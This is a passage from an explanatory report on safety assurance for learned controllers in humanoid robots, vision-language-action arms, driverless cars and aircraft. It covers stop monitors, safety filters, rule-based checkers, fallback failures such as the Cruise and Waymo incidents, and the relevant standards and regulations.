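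A cruder method is damping, in which each joint resists motion but follows no commands. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* describes a legged robot whose emergency stop damps the joints, after which the robot may settle to the ground. An engineer can prove, for every starting state and without examining the policy, that a torque that always opposes motion can only remove energy, but the proof does not establish where the robot will land. Synapticon's *The Robot Out of the Cage*, a supplier's announcement, proposes combining a safety-rated form of damping with protective zones that account for predicted falls.

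Learned falling is harder to verify. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy to avoid falls, soften them and get up again, and reports lower impact forces on a real G1. *SafeFall* (2025) uses one network to predict when a fall has become unavoidable and another to control the fall. The control network is trained to minimise damage to the robot rather than to protect bystanders, so a sideways fall that spares the robot's knees could land it on the person next to it.

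Formal stability proofs for neural controllers have so far covered systems with up to eight state variables. A humanoid with 29 joints has about 70, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot or hand touches something. For now, evidence that a learned policy can make the robot fall safely has to come from tests.

### Predicting whether the robot can stop

Stopping a robot on its feet requires knowing when that is possible. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a fixed stopping policy reaches a stable stance with at least a chosen probability, without falling or hitting anything on the way. The envelope resembles the set of recoverable states in a Simplex system. Computing it exactly is intractable for a humanoid, so the paper estimates it with a neural network.

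The training data came from triggering the stop in a simulator, at moments copied from recordings of a G1 carrying objects from a conveyor. Most of the unsafe cases involved the upper body hitting something while the legs stood still. The method then sampled more densely where the network made mistakes. In five new runs on the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70 per cent of the safe ones. It would have stopped the robot needlessly in the other 30 per cent of safe states.

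A high detection rate alone cannot show that such a monitor satisfies SIL 2, which applies to the whole protective function, including the stopping policy, and also covers how engineers developed it. Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2 because, at the strictest threshold, it caught 99.38 per cent of unsafe states in simulation. On the real robot it caught 94.1 per cent, which is below the 99 per cent they cite. When they raised the upper limit of floor friction in simulation, detection fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, because a braking robot can tip over its feet on a grippier floor.

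*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trains both the stopping policy and the networks that determine whether to use it. The training reward uses the old balance theory to favour steps that bring the capture point under control, so the theory guides the policy without constraining it. The policy stopped successfully from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated starting states taken from human movements. Its success rate began to drop sharply at speeds of 2 to 3 metres per second.

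Their system, Safe-Stop, makes two estimates. One is the probability that the stop will succeed. The other is a danger value, which the network learns from

V(now) = max(g, min(l, V(next)))

where g is positive when the robot is too low or tilted too far, and l is positive until it comes to rest. If g is −0.5, −0.3 and −0.6 at three successive moments and the robot comes to rest at the third, V at the start is −0.3. V therefore records how close the robot comes to falling before it stops. Safe-Stop attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for five control steps in a row, and otherwise it switches the joints to damping.

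In a test of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have failed, and Safe-Stop wrongly approved 31 of those. It also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. Always attempting the stop would cause 797 falls, whereas using Safe-Stop causes 31 failed stops and 2,257 damped falls, nearly three times as many falls in total. Safe-Stop is therefore worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop. Long and colleagues did not measure the relative harm, and they describe their damping policy as deliberately simple.

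In tests on a real G1 robot, the stopping policy failed in five of 90 attempts on the three easiest motions and in 28 of 30 on the hardest. The researchers did not record the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the networks' own estimates, so the experiment is weak evidence that those estimates are right.

### Standards for machines that can fall over

The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and the first part of its new edition covers the robot as an incomplete machine in an industrial setting (ISO, 2025). Its companion, ISO 13849, grades the safety-related parts of control systems by performance level, from a to e. The previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d with a redundant structure (Hoffmann, 2024).

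Doosan rates its arm's emergency stop at level e, with 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 35 million hours. Such ratings are possible because cutting the power stops an arm from any position, so engineers mainly have to count faults in the equipment. For a biped, they would also have to count the states from which a stop fails. In simulation, Safe-Stop's policy failed in 3.6 per cent of its attempts without any equipment faults.

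A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. According to the ISO proposal for it, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public and leaves out robots that a person steers continuously. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, with a wider enquiry vote still to come. The German standards body DIN lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026.

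China is also preparing rules, and Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes the overall plan. In December the government opened consultation on projects to write mandatory standards, including ones for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). These are proposals to write standards, so there are no technical limits to meet yet.

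The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, although the law firm Baker McKenzie points out that only those systems then need the outside assessment.

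"Self-evolving" could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude nearly every walking robot, because developers usually freeze the policy before they install it. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the term more broadly and expects most machine-learning components to need the stricter treatment. Manufacturers would also have to decide whether balancing is a safety function. There is a strong case that it is on a biped, because the policy that controls walking also keeps the robot from falling on people, whereas an arm's motion controller is separate from its stop.

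In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to the part of its AI Act that leaves detailed requirements to sector law. The European Commission must now add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The outside-assessment rule takes effect up to a year and a half earlier. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards that the EU recognises under the AI Act.

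### A safety layer under a vision-language-action model

Modern robots use learned models for more than walking. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" and outputs movements. It has no explicit map of free space. Several groups therefore place a conventional safety filter between the model and the motors to prevent collisions, while leaving the choice of task to the model.

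Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built such a filter for a fixed arm run by the model π0.5. Depth sensors map the occupied space, and the program solves Poisson's equation in the free space around it. The solution, h, is zero on every obstacle and positive elsewhere. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 1 metre, h could be x(1 − x), where x is the position in metres. It would then be 0.09 at 10 centimetres from a wall and 0.25 in the middle. The filter uses h as a control barrier function, adjusting the joint speeds so that h does not fall too fast at any of several hundred points on the arm and the object it is holding.

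The model plans ten times a second and the filter runs 150 times a second, so the filter can react to a moving hand before the model's next plan. The guarantee depends on the map containing every obstacle, the arm following the commanded speeds, and the held object not slipping far in the gripper.

Three systems were compared in 1,600 simulated episodes each. The baseline filter, *VLSA* (2025), protects only the end of the arm, and only from a single obstacle.

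| System | Avoided collisions | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 with VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, and the two completed tasks without a collision about equally often. In some episodes VLPSA pushed the arm off its path, and the model then reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In one group of tasks, completion fell from 49.5 per cent without a filter to 39.0 per cent with VLPSA. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem by guiding the arm back to its task after a detour.

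A filter that covers the whole arm should in principle prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions that still occurred to obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts with invisible collision shapes in the simulator that threw the arm off its commanded speeds. A real arm using the filter avoided clutter, a ball and an interfering person while completing two tasks in a row, but this demonstration had no measured failure rate.

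The fixed base matters more than these results suggest. When the obstacles are stationary, the filter can always command zero joint speed, which leaves h unchanged and the arm safe. A walking humanoid has no equivalent command, because freezing its joints mid-step would make it fall. Even a small dodge with one arm shifts its centre of mass. The filter assumes that the joints will follow its commands, but the balance controller may need to move them differently to keep the robot upright.

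## Driverless cars: learned driving with a conventional checker

Unlike a walking robot, a driverless car can stop and switch off without falling over. Engineers can therefore let a neural network drive and keep a simpler system ready to stop the car, much as the Simplex design does for a jet. This works only if the simpler system notices the danger and stopping is safe, and neither is certain on public roads.

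### From modules to one network

Early driverless cars divided the work among modules. Perception turned sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimated where each object would go, planning chose a path, and control computed the steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers could check each module's output by comparing the object list with what was on the road, testing whether the planned path stayed clear of every listed object, and measuring how closely the car followed the path. After a crash, they could look for the module where the error had occurred.

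Neural networks were already common inside these modules. NVIDIA's safety report describes driving software that runs more than 20 of them at once, alongside conventional algorithms. Perception therefore already lacked a proof of correctness. Decisions were easier to trace later in the chain, where an engineer could link a braking command to a written rule and to the object that triggered it.

In end-to-end driving, one large model takes in sensor data and produces a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. Training uses errors in the trajectory to adjust every part of the model, including the parts that process images, so the model learns which information to pass along. A hand-designed object list might record only a standing pedestrian when the images show someone about to step off the kerb. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous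 Miles* (2026), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, adds the practical argument that a system of many specialised modules becomes impossible to maintain at scale.

A purely end-to-end model has no object list, so nobody can check whether it detected a pedestrian before it chose a path. If the model outputs a trajectory, a conventional controller can still follow it with its stability margins intact, so this last step loses fewer guarantees. Those margins ensure that the car stays on the chosen path, but they don't prevent a collision if the path itself is unsafe.

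### Who overrules the learned driver

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the parts of its driving model exchange learned signals that people cannot read, but the model still outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a structured form that other software can check. A separate layer in the car checks every trajectory the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo does not say in either of its accounts what the car does after a rejection, for example whether the model proposes another trajectory or a simpler program applies the brakes.

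Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so the layer is not a conventional checker. Its limits may be fixed rules, but if a learned component judges whether a trajectory breaks them, the check is only as reliable as that component.

NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems side by side, an end-to-end model called Alpamayo and a classical system. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the classical system was fully traceable and had taken six or seven years to build. According to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, he said a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two. Alpamayo drives when the evaluator is confident that it can do so safely, and the classical system drives otherwise. An NVIDIA product brief (2025) diagrams the same choice, with the car's controls receiving either a validated plan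 from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan.

According to Huang, the evaluator switches to the classical system when its confidence in the learned driver is low, and the two systems can disagree without triggering a switch. Confidence is a weak test because a network can be confidently wrong about situations that were not in its training data. The switch also leaves the classical system to handle the situations that are hardest for the learned driver, which is the more skilful of the two. That is acceptable if the classical system only has to slow down and avoid hazards, but less so if it has to finish the manoeuvre.

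NVIDIA adds a second test that doesn't depend on confidence. In June 2026 it described a layer of deterministic, rule-based functions around the learned model, with its own perception and automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA first announced the two-system design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which it says offers level 2 driver assistance. At level 2 a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A robotaxi lacks that protection, so a good safety record in the CLA would not show that the evaluator is sufficient without a driver.

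### A following distance with a proof

In these accounts, neither company gives the formulas its checks use. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published its formulas in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua.

Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front. Suppose the front car is travelling at speed v_f and suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. It stops after v_f²/(2b_max). The car behind is travelling at v_r and takes a response time ρ to start braking. In the worst case it accelerates at a_max during that time, then brakes at b_min, the least braking the rule permits in this situation. The safe distance d is how much farther the rear car travels than the front one:

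d = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative.

In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. During the response time the rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second. It then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres, compared with the 60 metres that a two-second gap gives at this speed.

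The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. It falls to 19 metres if the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s². Someone has to choose these values, and cautious ones make a car leave gaps that other drivers will cut into. The standard IEEE 2846, to which NVIDIA contributed, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models need to cover, but does not specify the values.

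RSS assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, it does not travel the 56 metres allowed for its braking, and the car behind would have needed a gap of 135 metres. Mobileye accepts this limitation. Further rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where a parked car could hide a pedestrian, and the paper argues that there would be no collisions if every road user followed all the rules. When others break them, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause the crash.

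The formula also assumes that the positions and speeds it uses are correct. If perception places the front car 10 metres too far away, the true gap can be 10 metres too short, and if perception misses the car altogether, the rule can't account for it. Mobileye handles perception errors separately, running one perception system on cameras and another on radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) in the hope that they seldom fail together.

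### When the checker misses the same obstacle

If a checker uses the planner's list of objects and the list omits a pedestrian, both will treat the planned path as clear. Better rules don't help, because the pedestrian is missing from the data they are applied to. The chemical plant had the same problem when the controller and the shutdown system shared one level sensor.

Waymo says its driving model produces signals for trajectory validation, so the layer that checks the model depends at least partly on that model. Using cameras, lidar and radar together protects the car if one sensor fails, but it cannot correct a mistake in the model that combines their data. NVIDIA's guardrails have their own perception, which should catch more of these mistakes, although fog or a dirty sensor could still affect both the guardrails and the driving model.

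Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design of theirs, Perception Simplex, whose checker finds obstacles for itself. It groups lidar points with a conventional geometric algorithm, which is simple enough to analyse. An obstacle of height y at distance x is sure to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.3 metres, the checker would be sure to detect a one-metre obstacle from up to 70 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 70 metres from about 94 km/h. A half-metre obstacle is certain to be detected only within 20 metres, which lowers the safe speed to 46 km/h. The guarantee therefore holds only below a speed that depends on the smallest obstacle the designer wants to cover.

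This checker brakes too often, though, because it cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in and can stop the car for something harmless in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex therefore lets the checker use one output of the learned driver, the position of the lane markings. The checker brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. It can also report to the learned driver which limit its plan broke and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes if it doesn't.

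Safety engineers normally forbid a checker to rely on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues determine when it may do so by mapping which software functions feed which others. The checker may not use outputs that feed the learned obstacle detector, because a single fault in one of them could cause both to miss an obstacle. It also may not use outputs that depend on the detector, because that would create a loop the analysis doesn't cover.

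With this restriction, the checker still protects the car when only the learned obstacle detector fails, but it protects the car less well than before when the lane detector fails too. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an accident 20 per cent of the time, an unprotected missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the checker half the time. When both faults occur, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 92 per cent with no checker, 20 per cent with a checker that ignores lanes, and 56 per cent with one that uses them.

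The graph doesn't show how often both faults occur together, which matters a great deal. The two outputs are "independent" only in the sense that neither feeds the other. Both may still come from the same camera image, and in the experiments a single end-to-end network produced both, so glare could easily disturb them at once.

The team tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each combination of system and obstacle ten times. They made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle by replaying commands from a run on an empty road.

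| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A separate simulator used a planner that could accept the checker's limits. There, replanning let the car complete 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. No experiment combined the two links.

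The proofs assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still. The guarantee also holds for vehicles moving away, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that it suits motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that crosses a junction.

### Fallbacks that went wrong

The car industry calls its safe state a minimal-risk condition, and the manoeuvre to reach it a minimal-risk manoeuvre. NVIDIA's safety report explains that a driver-assistance system can return control to the driver after a fault, but a more highly automated car has to keep operating safely until it reaches the minimal-risk condition. The car usually does this by stopping in its lane or pulling over, though either can be the wrong choice.

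On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic.

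Exponent also found that one of the car's side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person. The perception error therefore caused harm after the crash by triggering the wrong fallback. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would remain stopped after similar collisions. Unlike the fighter jet's backup, which needs only the jet's own instruments, this fallback depended on detecting whether anyone was under the car.

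The next large failure happened because cars stayed stopped. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars performed well at first and the requests built up into the evening.

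City officials said Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One supervisor described videos of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

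A cautious rule can fail this way when requests reach remote staff faster than they can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If an outage raises the number received to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next will wait 15 minutes, even though each car is doing what its designers intended. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

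An analysis of one car would rate such a stop as low risk, because other drivers can easily go around a single stopped car. Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so clearing the road could mean moving them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but the learned driver now makes more of these decisions without a human check. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo and the city agree that the company also relies too much on emergency crews to move stopped cars.

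### Four standards, and evidence in place of proof

Four documents cover most of what developers are expected to show. None of them requires a proof that the driving network is safe.

| Document | Source of danger | What developers have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics or software | Ratings for each hazard, and requirements traced through to tests |
| ISO 21448 | A system that works as designed but not well enough, or that people foreseeably misuse | Known and newly found dangerous scenarios, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
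| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors that come from training data, from the model or from changed conditions | Safety requirements for the AI, control of its data sets, test results and monitoring in service |
| UL 4600 | Anything that makes the whole operation unsafe, including maintenance and remote staff | A safety case, independent assessment and indicators tracked on the road |

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of the functional safety standard IEC 61508. It rates each hazard from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. A driverless car has no driver to prevent the harm, which raises the ratings. NVIDIA reports that its in-car operating system meets ASIL D. This is good evidence that the computer will run the driving network correctly, but it doesn't show that the network drives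 well.

ISO 21448 covers that question. NVIDIA's report gives the example that a car must only rarely fail to detect a pedestrian in its path. The software's misclassification of the impact in the Cruise crash was also a danger of this kind, because it could happen without any part breaking. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards' concerns to learned components, so developers have to show, for example, that the training data includes enough people lying on the road. Of the four standards, only UL 4600 is broad enough to cover a backlog of requests to remote staff. It lists many hazards that a developer must consider, but doesn't set a minimum level of driving safety.

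A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, says that Waymo's safety case explains the system, how the company developed it and measures safety, and what the tests found. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new kind of area or introduces a new vehicle. Unlike a Lyapunov proof, a safety case depends on a sample of situations and on people's judgement that the sample is good enough.

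Much of that sample comes from simulation, because nobody can drive far enough to encounter every rare danger. Waymo also uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving on the road and in simulation, and says that without one the driver might be "grading its own homework". But Waymo derives the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model handles some kind of road closure badly, the car may drive past the closure, the simulator may seldom produce one like it, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo supplements these tools with expert judgement and reports from riders, which don't share the model's weaknesses.

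The evidence from real roads is stronger. By December 2025 Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and it reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. No analytic driving system ever had a record like this. But the record relies on Waymo's own reporting, and company reports can be false. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, which omitted the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

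A good average can also hide a situation in which the cars regularly fail, as it did for the aircraft collision avoidance networks. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars had driven past closed ramps into roadworks. A check against physical limits and traffic laws would stop such a trajectory only if the car had recognised the closure. On 17 November 2026, five months after that recall, California ordered Waymo off its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United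 States. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

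## How aviation regulators approve learned components

Aviation regulators approve an airliner's software before it carries passengers, whereas California ordered Waymo off its freeways after the cars had already been using them. Aviation regulators therefore have to decide in advance what evidence would show that a neural network is safe.

For conventional software, most of that evidence follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. Engineers first assess how severe a failure could be, which determines the software's level, from A (a failure could destroy the aircraft) to E (a failure would not affect safety). They then write increasingly detailed requirements and implement them in code. They must show that the code implements every requirement and that each line traces back to one.

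Engineers also derive the tests from the requirements. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests ran. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests miss a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line is unnecessary.

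### One test, full coverage

A learned policy can pass both checks and still be dangerous. Take the two-neuron network that reproduces the pendulum's small-angle law:

u = −ReLU(2θ + ω) + ReLU(−2θ − ω)

A program for this network needs only a table of six weights and a short loop that multiplies, adds and turns negative results into zero. Suppose a test starts with the rod at rest, leaning 0.1 radians to the right. One neuron receives an input of 0.2 and passes it on, while the second receives −0.2, so the program takes the other branch and sets that neuron's output to zero. The command is −0.2, which correctly pushes the rod back to the left. This single test runs every line and takes every decision both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so the coverage is complete even for Level A.

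Now suppose the last weight has the wrong sign:

u = −ReLU(2θ + ω) − ReLU(−2θ − ω)

The test still passes, with the same full coverage. But when the rod leans 0.1 radians to the left, the command is again −0.2, which pushes the rod further left until it falls. Structural coverage can't reveal this error, because the code is correct and the error is in the table of weights.

Traceability is just as easy to satisfy. An engineer can write the requirement "the program shall evaluate the network with the approved weights" and trace every line and every weight to it. That ensures correct arithmetic, but it doesn't connect any weight with the need to keep the rod upright. A reviewer might spot one wrong sign among six weights, but would probably miss it among the more than 8,000 in the network that won the drone race in Abu Dhabi.

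Large networks have the same problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can give 100 per cent coverage. A stricter rule could require each neuron to be on in one test and off in another, which would have caught the wrong sign. But a modest number of tests might meet that rule for all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network and still leave nearly all of the 2^300 on-off combinations untried.

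Under DO-178C, a requirement about the pendulum leaning left would have led to a test that caught the error. Engineers can write such a requirement for a pendulum, but they often choose a network because they can't write one, for example when the software has to recognise a runway from the brightness of a million pixels.

### What flight hours can show

The obvious alternative is to fly the network until its record speaks for itself. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, this chance has to be no more than 0.05, so

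T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

The table applies this formula to the rates that regulators usually accept for large airliners.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| C | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
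| D | Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |

One unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century. One failure would raise the required total to 4.7 billion hours, and any significant change to the software would restart the count. Simulation is faster, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in flight.

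Nobody demonstrates such rates for conventional software either, and DO-178C doesn't assign software a failure rate. It relies on a disciplined process and a design that other engineers can read and criticise. A neural network lacks a readable design, and at Levels A and B no feasible amount of testing makes up for that. Testing is more feasible at Level C, since 100 aircraft would collect 300,000 hours in a year.

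### Following one requirement through learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a replacement called learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's early reasoning that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process, and that the main difficulty is guaranteeing performance on data the network has never seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

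A small neural network built by the avionics company Collins Aerospace illustrates the steps. It recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a bad recommendation mostly wastes fuel. Suppose that, for at least 99 per cent of recommendations, following the advice must use no more than 1 per cent more fuel than following the original algorithm's choice (these figures are invented).

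The engineers first define the operating domain, the conditions in which the function has to work. Here it might be a range for each of five inputs: weight, air temperature, wind, distance left and current altitude. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into boxes to check how much data falls in each. Splitting each range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as in formal verification, which is why the paper calls complete coverage a significant engineering hurdle.

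The engineers then translate the requirement into requirements for the data. The data must cover the whole domain, and each example must have the original algorithm's output as its label. The engineers must also keep a separate set for testing. They record which data and training run produced each version of the network.

After training, they need evidence that the network generalises, meaning it performs well on cases it wasn't trained on. Suppose it breaks the 1 per cent fuel limit on 40 of 10,000 test flights, or 0.4 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share is below about 0.52 per cent, so the network meets the requirement. This holds only if the test flights resemble the flights in service. Even then, all 40 failures might involve heavy aircraft on very hot days, and the network might be wrong every time in those conditions.

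The engineers could rule this out by testing every box separately. Showing a 99 per cent success rate in one box takes about 300 tests without a failure, so 100,000 boxes would take 30 million tests. That is practical here because the original algorithm can label the cases automatically. A network that looks for runways has no such algorithm to copy, so people would have to collect and label the images.

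The engineers must then verify the network again as it will run on the aircraft, and show that rounding on the aircraft's computer has not made performance worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the approval does not automatically carry over if the hardware or software platform later changes.

Finally, someone has to monitor the function in service. The software could withhold its advice when an input falls outside the operating domain, and the airline could compare predicted fuel use with actual fuel use. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, shifts in the data and cyber threats after deployment.

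By the end, the fuel requirement traces to a data set, a test result and a monitor, but still not to any particular weight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins agreed on what evidence the company had to supply for the real function, and recorded this in an approved "issue paper". They deliberately chose a Level D function for this first trial. Cofer, a co-author of the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues, works for Collins.

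### The rules in late 2026

General rules for learned components are still in draft in both Europe and the United States. EASA classifies AI applications by how much they leave to people. At AI Level 1 the system helps a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may work with little or no real-time human intervention.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from examples labelled with the right answer) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). Reinforcement learning is to be covered later.

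Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was planned for 2026 but had not appeared by September. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to drones and ground handling.

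In the meantime, EASA uses its guidance, a series of "concept papers", to set special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained by supervised learning before installation, and none in components at Level A or B. In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a new draft of the guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic) and AI Level 3. The consultation closed in August, and the draft does not authorise anyone to fly such a system.

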